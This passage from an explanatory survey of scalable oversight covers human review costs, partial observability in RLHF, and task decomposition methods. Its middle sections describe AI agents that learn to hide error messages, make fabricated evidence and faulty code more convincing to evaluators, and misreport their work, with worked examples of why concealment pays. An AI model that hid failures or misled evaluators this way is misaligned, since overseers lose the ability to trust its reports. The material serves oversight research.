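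Both studies measured precision, but neither measured how much time low visibility adds. Annotating a maize image took about 25 minutes, but Li and colleagues didn't compare times under the two sets of rules. Zhu and colleagues report about two minutes per object but didn't time the hidden parts separately. They note that an object's full shape can be quicker to draw than its visible part because the full shape is simpler. A hidden edge may therefore take little time to draw, even though nobody can check it against the photograph.

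The hidden edge does exist, so another source can sometimes provide the missing standard. In *Amodal Ground Truth and Completion in the Wild*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) call hand-drawn outlines of hidden shapes subjective and use three-dimensional data to establish the true shapes.

### Outlining tumours on different scans

Doctors who plan radiotherapy outline on a scan the region to treat. An error in the outline affects every treatment session. Researchers often ask several doctors to outline the same tumour, then measure how far apart the outlines are.

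*Decreased 3D observer variation with matched CT-MRI* (Rasch, Steenbakkers and colleagues, 2010) also measured time. Ten specialists outlined tumours in the upper throat, behind the nose, in ten patients. They marked the outlines on CT scans, with a separate MRI scan available. A year later they outlined the same tumours again, this time with an MRI scan aligned with the CT, clearer instructions, an anatomical atlas, and software that made them open a side or front view before drawing.

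| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the outlines (standard deviation) | 4.4 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Spread at the lower edge of the tumour | 7.7 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Share of the surface where at least 8 of 10 doctors meant to follow the same boundary | 36% | 64% |
| Corrections doctors made to their own outline | 51 | 33 |
| Time per outline | 15 min | 11 min |

The doctors agreed more and took less time. Rasch and colleagues identified causes of the earlier disagreement that correspond closely to the three conditions. Doctors had disagreed most about the tumour's lower edge, which is hard to see in horizontal slices, and those who chose to open the side views in the first round had disagreed less. The doctors had also lacked a shared standard. When a tumour had invaded a muscle, some included the whole muscle and others only a margin around the visible tumour, until the new instructions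 required the whole structure. CT also shows little contrast between soft tissues, so the boundary was hard to locate without MRI.

The scan, instructions and views all changed together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The doctors had also outlined these patients before, so practice may have helped. Their second outlines enclosed a fifth less volume, which probably reduced the number of corrections. Corrections fell by 35% per outline, but by only about 20% per square centimetre. The researchers didn't know the tumours' true extent, so they could measure agreement but not accuracy. The timings also leave out the work of aligning the scans and writing better instructions.

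Studies of lung tumours suggest that an extra scan helps most where the first one leaves the boundary unclear. A PET scan shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. *Impact of Anatomical Location on Value of CT-PET* (Fitton, Steenbakkers and colleagues, 2008) found that adding PET to CT improved doctors' agreement on the boundary mainly where the tumour met collapsed lung. Where it met the rest of the lung, doctors varied about as much with PET as without it.

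Adding other scans to CT improves agreement between doctors by varying amounts. In *FDG-PET/CT imaging for tumor staging and definition of tumor volumes*, the largest of four doctors' tumour outlines averaged 2.31 times the volume of the smallest on CT alone, and 1.46 times with PET. *Chest Magnetic Resonance Imaging Decreases Inter-observer Variability of Gross Target Volume* covers lung tumours that were difficult to outline even with PET. The overlap between doctors' outlines was 0.56 on CT, 0.60 with PET and 0.67 with MRI added to both.

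Doctors sometimes agree less when they have more imaging to look at. *GTV delineation in supraglottic laryngeal carcinoma* reports that agreement on the outlines of larynx tumours fell from 0.61 with CT alone to 0.57 with MRI added, a small but statistically significant drop. In *Considerable interobserver variation in delineation of pancreatic cancer on 3DCT and 4DCT*, doctors outlined four patients' tumours on ordinary CT and on CT that also captures breathing movement. Their outlines varied more on the scans with movement, with a spread of 0.80 cm against 0.63 cm, even though they rated the two tasks equally difficult on average.

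In one of those four patients, much of the disagreement was about whether to include a single lymph node in the outline. Leaving the node out of the analysis reduced the spread on the moving scan from 0.90 cm to 0.49 cm. A clearer picture might not have resolved that disagreement, because the doctors may have differed over what to include.

These agreement figures don't measure how much more of doctors' time the extra scans take. *Multimodality imaging with CT, MR and FDG-PET for radiotherapy target volume delineation* gives a hint. Radiologists and other clinicians outlined throat tumours under time constraints, and they finished all the CT outlines, 51 of 55 on MRI, and 42 of 55 using both together. But one radiologist accounted for 10 of the 13 missing combined outlines, so most of the shortfall may reflect that person's pace or schedule.

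### When rejecting an answer takes extra work

People may also leave an error alone because of what the interface asks them to do after reporting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure taken from it, and decided whether the figure was correct. The figures were presented as extracted by an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to type the right one.

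The first three tables served as a separate experimental treatment, so the scores cover the other seven. Four of those had a wrong figure and three had a right one. Workers who had to type a replacement rejected fewer figures overall, so they undercorrected more (accepted more wrong figures) and overcorrected less (rejected fewer right ones). Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

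Accuracy can rise while people miss more errors, because it is an average over right and wrong figures. If u is the rate of undercorrection and o the rate of overcorrection, then on these seven tables

accuracy = [4(1 − u) + 3(1 − o)] / 7

Suppose, as an invented example, that undercorrection rises by 3 percentage points and overcorrection falls by about 9. Accuracy still rises by 2 points. The workers avoid roughly two overcorrections for every extra error they miss, so the change is harmful overall if missing an error is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct figure.

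Beck and colleagues attribute the fall in corrections to workers avoiding effort. That could explain both effects, since a worker avoiding typing will accept doubtful figures whether they are right or wrong. But some workers may also have found, while looking for a replacement, that the original figure was right. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. It disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for the workers' characteristics and time on the task, although the fall in overcorrection remained.

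Detection varied far more with the type of error than with the typing requirement. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Another table required workers to distinguish two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Its figure was technically correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it.

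Workers spent about 55 seconds per table on average, whether or not they judged it correctly, so a developer couldn't have used the time log to pick out the mistaken judgements. In the cost model, 55 seconds per output and a 10% fault rate would mean about 11 minutes of inspection for each misspelt number found and about 30 minutes for each error of definition, assuming all types of error take equally long to inspect.

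A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest the workers may already have been doing their best, though they note the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start were also no better at catching later errors than those who saw three right ones.

### Attitudes to AI

Some of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The association between attitudes and catching errors persisted after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task.

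The researchers call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been more careful for some other reason. The test also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven supposed AI figures were wrong. With a system that is right nine times out of ten, sceptics would have many more chances to reject a right answer and could lose their advantage in accuracy. They might still be the better choice if missed errors do much more harm than unnecessary corrections.

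Experts also tend to accept what a system suggests. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, had 18 clinicians label medical terms in patients' notes for about eight hours each. When the software pre-filled some labels, the clinicians still changed wrong ones, but they were slightly more hesitant to fix a label attached to the wrong words, and they added fewer labels for terms the software had missed. A missing label, like an object that a segmentation model misses, leaves nothing on the screen to check. In exit surveys, the clinicians said they had been thorough and reported no change in their behaviour.

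### Many quick labels or a few careful ones

A developer with a fixed budget can have people check many outputs quickly or a few carefully. In the hard batch of the cost model, reviewers spent 600,000 seconds on 1,000 outputs and found 50 of the 100 faults. If they had instead spent that time on a random 100 outputs, at 100 minutes each, and caught 90% of the faults in them, they would have found only about 9, because the other 900 outputs would have gone unread. If the aim is to repair as many outputs as possible, the quick checks are better.

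Whether quick or careful checks are better may depend on whether the developer wants to train a system on the verdicts or estimate how often it fails. The quick checks give an estimated fault rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%, while the careful ones give about 9%. Although the careful sample is small, the developer can use it to estimate how many faults quick reviewers miss.

Quick labels are often more useful for the same labour when their errors are random. In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study, marking the errors improved the model more than rewriting the translations did, for the same labour. Developers can also collect several quick labels for one output and take the majority answer. The table below applies majority voting to the detection rates Beck and colleagues measured. It assumes that nine workers, drawn at random, judge each figure independently.

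| Type of error | Caught by one worker | Caught by a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt number | 82% | 99% |
| Wrong year or category | 77% | 97% |
| Misapplied definition | 31% | 11% |

A majority vote over nine judgements takes about eight minutes of work in total and is almost certain to catch a misspelt number. It is less likely than a single worker to catch an error of definition, because most workers get the definition wrong and outvote those who understand it. Eight minutes from somebody who knows the definitions would be more useful. A reward model trained on the workers' verdicts would have a similar problem, since more labels would make it reproduce the common mistake more precisely.

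Some AI safety researchers argue that scalable oversight is mainly a problem of quantity, as it was for Amodei and colleagues. On this view, people could judge almost any single action by a near-future AI system, but there will be too many actions to judge them all. Developers therefore have to limit the review time for each action, and whatever a reviewer can't judge within that limit goes unsupervised. A useful oversight method would help reviewers catch a larger share of errors in the same amount of time, or the same share in less time.

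The argument seems strongest for systems only slightly more capable than people. A harmful action by such a system could easily get past a reviewer who had ten minutes, but it is hard to believe that the system would often do something harmful that nobody could recognise even with a whole project's budget to spend on checking that one action. The argument also gives developers a reason to optimise how much they spend on each label. If larger models learn more from each label, developers may do better with fewer, more expensive labels. They would also have to account for delays, because an agent may sit idle while it waits for approval, and training works less well when labels arrive late.

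One objection is that it may not make sense to measure the effort of checking a single action. A left turn in a maze is good or bad only as part of a route. Defenders of the quantitative view reply that a reviewer can judge the route by where it ends and how long it took. Someone reviewing a change to a program can ask what the change was for and whether it does that safely. She can judge how good the solution is without finding the best one herself. This reply works when a task divides into steps with clear purposes, but less well when a step's effects depend on many other steps.

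A more serious objection is that detection may stop improving with more time, as it would in Bowman and colleagues' case where nobody can judge the work correctly. The errors of definition in Beck and colleagues' experiment are an intermediate case. The workers did badly at about a minute per table, and repeating their judgements wouldn't have helped, but the experts who had labelled the tables beforehand could supply the right answers. A defender of the quantitative view can count expertise among the resources needed to find an error, but this defence fails where no expert has the answer.

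To find out whether more time would help reviewers, a developer could plant known faults in a set of outputs and give reviewers different amounts of time to find them. If the detection rate keeps rising with time, more time or a method that saves time will improve oversight. If it levels off well below 100%, reviewers need something else, such as a better view, a clearer standard or help with the search. The test covers only faults that somebody knew how to plant, so it can't rule out errors that nobody would recognise.

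## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by repeatedly showing a person two short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The method taught one robot a backflip with about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. Another robot, meant to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

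The people watching knew what a grasp was and could see the whole video, but it didn't show depth clearly, so a real grasp and a fake one looked the same. This is partial observability, in which the evaluator sees only some of what the system did or caused. The researchers could fix the problem because they had noticed the fake grasps. People who rate a chatbot's answers without seeing the web pages it read are in a similar position.

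### From a run to a rating

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what ordinary RLHF learns under partial observability. In its model, an agent passes through a sequence of states, each of which describes the whole situation at one moment, such as which programs a computer has installed. The true value of a complete run s is its return G(s), the sum of its states' rewards. The evaluator sees only an observation o = O(s), such as a log file, and different runs may produce the same log.

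On reading the log, she forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability she gives to each run that might lie behind it. Her rating of the log is the average return under that belief:

rating(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

When she compares two logs, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts her choice from these ratings instead of the true returns. Ordinary RLHF ignores this difference and treats her choice between two logs as a choice between the runs behind them. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore assigns each run the rating of its log, apart from a constant added to every run:

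G_obs(s) = rating(O(s))

Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues write this average as J_obs(π) for a policy π, and the average true return as J(π). The person wants a high J, but training maximises J_obs. The same problem affects DPO.

The two averages would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. She would still misjudge individual runs, but her errors would cancel out. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

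### Why hiding a failure pays

Suppose an agent installs software, and a success is worth 1 and a failure −1. (The numbers are invented.) A successful installation writes nothing to the log, while a failed one writes an error message unless the agent discards it. When the evaluator sees no error message, she believes that success is 80% likely, so her rating is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

A hidden failure gets this rating too, while a visible failure gets −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one about 83% of the time, although the software is equally broken in both cases.

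The table compares careful agents, which succeed 90% of the time, with careless ones, which succeed half the time.

| Agent | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, shows errors | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Careful, hides errors | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Careless, shows errors | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Careless, hides errors | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Training favours hiding errors. It also stops rewarding careful work, because an agent that hides its errors gets 0.6 for every run whether or not the installation worked. Even a small penalty on careful work, such as one for extra computing time, would make training favour the careless agent that hides its errors.

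A more suspicious evaluator wouldn't solve the problem. If she thought success only 10% likely when she saw no error, she would rate a log with no errors at −0.8, which is still better than the −1 for a visible failure. Changing what the log contains would help more. If every successful installation left a confirmation that the agent couldn't forge, the evaluator would know that an installation without one had failed, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding the failure.

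### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator misjudges each run with two quantities, the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

In the example, a hidden failure has an overestimation error of 1.6, and a silent success has an underestimation error of 0.4. Averaging each type of error over the runs that a policy π produces gives the policy's average overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), and average underestimation error, Ē⁻(π).

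They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, π_ref. It shows deceptive inflation if it makes the evaluator overestimate more and looks better to her:

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

It shows overjustification if it makes her underestimate less but is worse in fact:

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. If the student instead spends the whole hour on the details, the adviser learns more about the work, but the two have no time left to plan.

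In AXRP's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons confirms that the reference policy in his team's research is the one that best satisfies people's actual preferences.

Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that RLHF has learned G_obs from unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, a policy π_obs that only appears optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy π* that is optimal but doesn't appear so.

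A short argument shows why. For every run, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so for every policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Replacing π* with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side can increase only if Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. If Ē⁺ rises, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs has risen too. If Ē⁻ falls, π_obs meets the definition of overjustification, because J has fallen.

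In the installation example, replacing the careful agent that shows errors with the careless one that hides them raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 0.8 and lowers Ē⁻ from 0.36 to 0.2. The careless agent therefore meets the definitions of both faults, even though it has done nothing to justify itself to the evaluator. Her underestimation fell only because there were fewer successes to underrate, so "overjustification" covers more than the student's behaviour. "Deceptive" is also a technical term here and doesn't require intent.

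The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be small. RLHF can also select the best available action even when the evaluator overrates it, as in a case Lang and colleagues construct.

### When suspicion makes things worse

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. The log records successes, so if it has no message about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error message. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 when the failure is visible and −5 when it is hidden, in the setting they tested.

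If the CUDA installation works half the time and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either thing, the averages are as follows.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

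If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that missing output means a hidden failure will rate stopping at −4.4, and will rate trying to install CUDA with any errors shown at −2.5, its true value. Because of this suspicion, RLHF teaches the agent overjustification, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail so that the evaluator can see it isn't hiding an error.

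Lang and colleagues trained policies with simulated evaluators who had varying levels of suspicion. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. In a second example, about showing unwanted detail to prove that an installation had worked, the results matched the theory in all but four settings. These experiments check the mathematics, but they don't test whether people form beliefs as the simulated evaluators do.

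### What developers can recover if they know the beliefs

A developer who knows how the evaluator interprets a silent log can correct for that interpretation. In the invented installation example, the evaluator's comparisons imply that she rates a silent log 1.6 higher than a visible error. Ordinary RLHF treats this as the difference in value between success and failure. But if she believes that a silent log means success 80% of the time, and a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, the true difference is 1.6/0.8 = 2.

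That calculation depends on knowing how bad a hidden failure is. Let a be the value of a success and h the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure fixed at −1. The rating of a silent log gives one equation:

0.8a + 0.2h = 0.6

The true values, a = 1 and h = −1, satisfy it. The values a = 0.5 and h = 1 also satisfy it, but they would make a hidden failure better than a success. More comparisons of the same logs can't show which values are right, because the evaluator would make the same choices in either case.

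Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. They prove that a return function G̃ fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best. G′ is any function that can come from giving rewards to individual states and whose average under the evaluator's beliefs is zero for every log. If the only such function is zero, the feedback determines the true returns up to a constant.

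More varied logs can remove the ambiguity. Suppose some logs contain a warning that leads the evaluator to think success is only 50% likely, so she rates them 0. This gives a second equation, 0.5a + 0.5h = 0, which together with the first gives a = 1 and h = −1.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the feedback can't show that one success is worth more than the other. The learner may therefore reward the agent for discarding errors.

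Lang and colleagues tested a learner that used the evaluator's true beliefs in four settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. The learner chose the right action in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because the theory left the answer ambiguous. They also constructed a case where a return function fits the feedback perfectly but leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

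When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. A developer who assumed 70% instead of 80% in the installation example would infer a gap of about 2.3 instead of 2. A bigger obstacle is that nobody reading a log of several thousand lines forms probabilities over every sequence of states that might have produced it.

### Modelling what a person notices

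*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with a model closer to how people think. It assumes that a person judges a run by a limited set of features, such as whether a program is valid and whether it has a security hole. The true value of a run is a weighted sum of the features it has, and the person's feedback is a sum, with the same weights, of the features she believes it has.

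An evaluator's beliefs about a run can be wrong because she wasn't shown part of it, such as a discarded error message, or because she saw all of it but couldn't judge it, as when a mathematician misses a flaw in a proof.

In an example adapted from Lang and Forré's analysis, with invented weights, valid code is worth 3 and a security hole lowers its value by 5. A reviewer who misses a hole rates the program at 3. If he never notices holes, his feedback is consistent with any weight for them, including a positive one, so a system trained on that feedback could learn to reward security holes.

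Now suppose he notices a hole in another valid program and rates it −2. Given what he noticed each time, a learner can infer that validity adds 3 to a rating and a hole subtracts 5, and can then correct the first rating from 3 to −2. Without that information, it would have two programs with the same features but ratings of 3 and −2, and would probably estimate a value in between.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted combination of the features people believe they see in the runs they evaluate. To meet this condition, people must sometimes notice each kind of problem, but they needn't notice it every time. Even the low detection rate for errors of definition in Beck and colleagues' experiment could be enough in principle, provided the learner knew which errors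 the workers had caught.

Developers don't have a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré suggest taking them from a large AI model. Such models represent their input as long lists of numbers, and earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of those numbers. The proposed method has three steps:

1. Represent each observation in a way that reflects what the human evaluator would believe about it.
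2. Find weights on those numbers that predict her feedback.
3. Apply the same weights to the model's own representation of the full run.

The first step is difficult. If information is missing from what the evaluator sees, the developer can give the model the same restricted view. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model trains on exactly what the evaluator saw. But if the evaluator sees everything and misunderstands it, a capable model given the same view would notice what she misses.

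Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They acknowledge that a prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal representation. An earlier version may also have different blind spots than a person does. They present these ideas as preliminary and haven't tested them.

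### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with real people whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a programming challenge from the APPS dataset.

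For the questions, they trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses. For programs, they had too few human judgements to learn a reward. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

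The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to evaluate answers, and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students to evaluate programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which model had produced the output, and they earned more for correct judgements. The study used 250 questions for each task.

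| | Answers, reward from similar arguments | Answers, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs approved (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong human judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the worst case, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The last row uses only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so it isn't distorted by differences in which questions they failed.

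The models had learned several ways to be convincing. Before RLHF, their arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, a model made up statistics, and the evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs usually failed an evaluator's first test before RLHF, but afterwards they could pass all three to five tests the evaluator tried. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so evaluators had to rely more on the tests.

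Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators tried less hard. They spent an average of 558 seconds on programs written after RLHF, compared with 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

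The result for programs is less surprising than it may seem, because a model rewarded for passing two easy tests should learn to pass easy tests. The question-answering results are better evidence about learning from human judgements. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Wen and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself, not with the best possible policy, so the study doesn't directly test Lang and colleagues' theorem.

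The two tasks also differ in why people missed errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute could get through only about a fifth of one in three minutes. Much of the evidence went unread, so more time might have helped. The students could see all of the code and run it, but they had trouble understanding it or thinking of a test that would expose the fault.

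### Reports written by the agent

In Lang and colleagues' model, what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world, and the agent can affect what she sees only by changing that state. They deliberately leave out cases where the agent tells the evaluator what happened, such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. An evaluator who relies on such a report may have no separate log to compare it with.

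Research from 2024 suggests that models can learn to give misleading accounts of their work. Lang and Forré describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model secretly altered a file and convinced a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist. Wen and colleagues point out that this experiment used rewards designed to be exploitable, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same behaviour. According to OpenAI's safety report on its 2024 model o1, which Lang and colleagues also cite, the model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. Neither finding shows how often current agents misreport what they did.

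One remedy Lang and colleagues mention is to combine cheap evaluations of partial records with expensive evaluations of complete ones. Suppose a developer audits a random share q of the runs in the installation example, and an audit always reveals a hidden failure. The agent gains 1.6 by hiding a failure that nobody audits. If the developer subtracts a penalty k from the usual −1 whenever an audit finds a hidden failure, hiding stops paying on average when

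k > 1.6(1 − q)/q

The penalty for hiding errors has to exceed 1.6 if the developer audits half the runs, and 14.4 if it audits one run in ten. Without that penalty, audits still reward the agent for succeeding more often, but they give it no reason to show its errors unless the developer audits every run.

The calculation depends on the auditor recognising a failure once she has the full record. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task often missed failures even though they could see the whole program.

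## Dividing a judgement into parts a person can check

Reviewers can approve faulty programs even when they can read all the code, as the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. One response is to ask them about parts of the program instead of the whole. A reviewer who can't tell whether a long program is correct may still be able to tell whether one function handles an empty list. If the answers to such questions together determine whether the program is correct, a reviewer who answers them reliably has judged the whole program.

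Several oversight methods use this idea. They differ in who divides the task, who answers the small questions and what a system learns from the answers.

### Iterated amplification

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for its public transport. A snap judgement may be badly wrong, and it would take about ten years to see how a design works out. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) suggest asking which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be divided further. To compare construction costs, for example, someone can look up similar projects and estimate how this one differs.

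Their method, iterated amplification, trains a learner X with the help of a person H:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. X answers the subquestion, and H may then ask more.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.

The loop then repeats with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X learns next. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H divides questions and combines answers, and this model generates X's training data.

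One of their toy tasks shows how the range of questions grows. A shuffle σ moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles. The system can look up the result of a single shuffle. To find the result of eight, H asks where x is after four, then where an item in that position goes after four more:

σ⁸(x) = σ⁴(σ⁴(x))

If X can handle up to 7 shuffles, H can answer questions about up to 15 by using X twice and looking up one more shuffle. Five such extensions take X from 1 shuffle to 63.

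On this and four similar tasks, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

However, a hand-written algorithm played H in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can divide real tasks this way.

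### Recursive reward modelling

X learned by imitating answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applies the same idea to rewards, so that people judge a system's work instead of producing examples of it. They first train an agent, A₁, on tasks they can judge without help. A₁ then helps them judge the work of A₂, which helps them judge the work of A₃, and so on.

The paper's main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

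This approach depends on work being easier to judge than to produce. The paper supports this assumption with a comparison from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The comparison fits proofs and programs less well, because even a careful reader can miss their flaws.

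The list of things to check also has to be complete. If nobody assesses whether the novel's plot is original, training may produce an agent that copies plots. The paper proposes that one agent draw up the list and another look for omissions. People do a smaller share of the evaluation at each successive level, so they rely more on their assistants. *AI Alignment* adds that people would need transparency tools to prevent deceptive behaviour in the reward model or the agent.

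### Summarising a book from its parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with human labellers on book summaries in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The researchers trained GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries. They repeated this until only one summary remained. At each step the model also saw summaries of what came before. Labellers worked on individual steps, either writing a summary or choosing the better of two. The researchers trained the model on the results, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

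To test the model, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. Some human summaries also got these scores, but the human average was well above the model's. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency.

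Training on the opening of each book, up to the first summary of summaries, worked about as well as training on the whole tree. The model could evidently apply what it had learned from the opening to the rest, but this also means feedback on the higher levels added little. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor lower-level summaries may have made the higher ones hard to judge, since labellers agreed less when the text was incoherent.

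### Marking the wrong step of a solution

A worked solution to a mathematics problem is already divided into steps, so a reviewer can mark the line where it goes wrong, much as an annotator can click on a patch of lawn wrongly included in an image mask.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of reward model that can learn from such solutions. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model predicts whether each step is right, given the problem and the earlier steps. If two mistakes cancel out, the solution will pass a check of its final answer but should fail a check of each step.

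*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential early comparison, trained reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Labelling each step produced better reward models than giving the whole solution a single verdict or checking its final answer, regardless of the amount of data. A large reward model supplied the step labels and the verdicts, so the comparison doesn't measure how useful human labels are. The paper leaves open whether the single verdict or the final-answer check is the fairer baseline.

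*MM-PRM* (2025) notes that human labels for steps are good but expensive, because the labellers must be able to follow the mathematics. Many researchers now estimate the labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. If six of eight attempts reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) samples 15 solutions to each problem and 8 continuations from each step. If each solution had ten steps, the model would generate 1,200 continuations per problem without human labour.

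Such a score measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. A capable model may recover from a mistake, and a correct step in a very hard problem may rarely lead to the answer. The method also needs a known answer or an automatic checker, so it can't directly label work that nobody knows how to judge.

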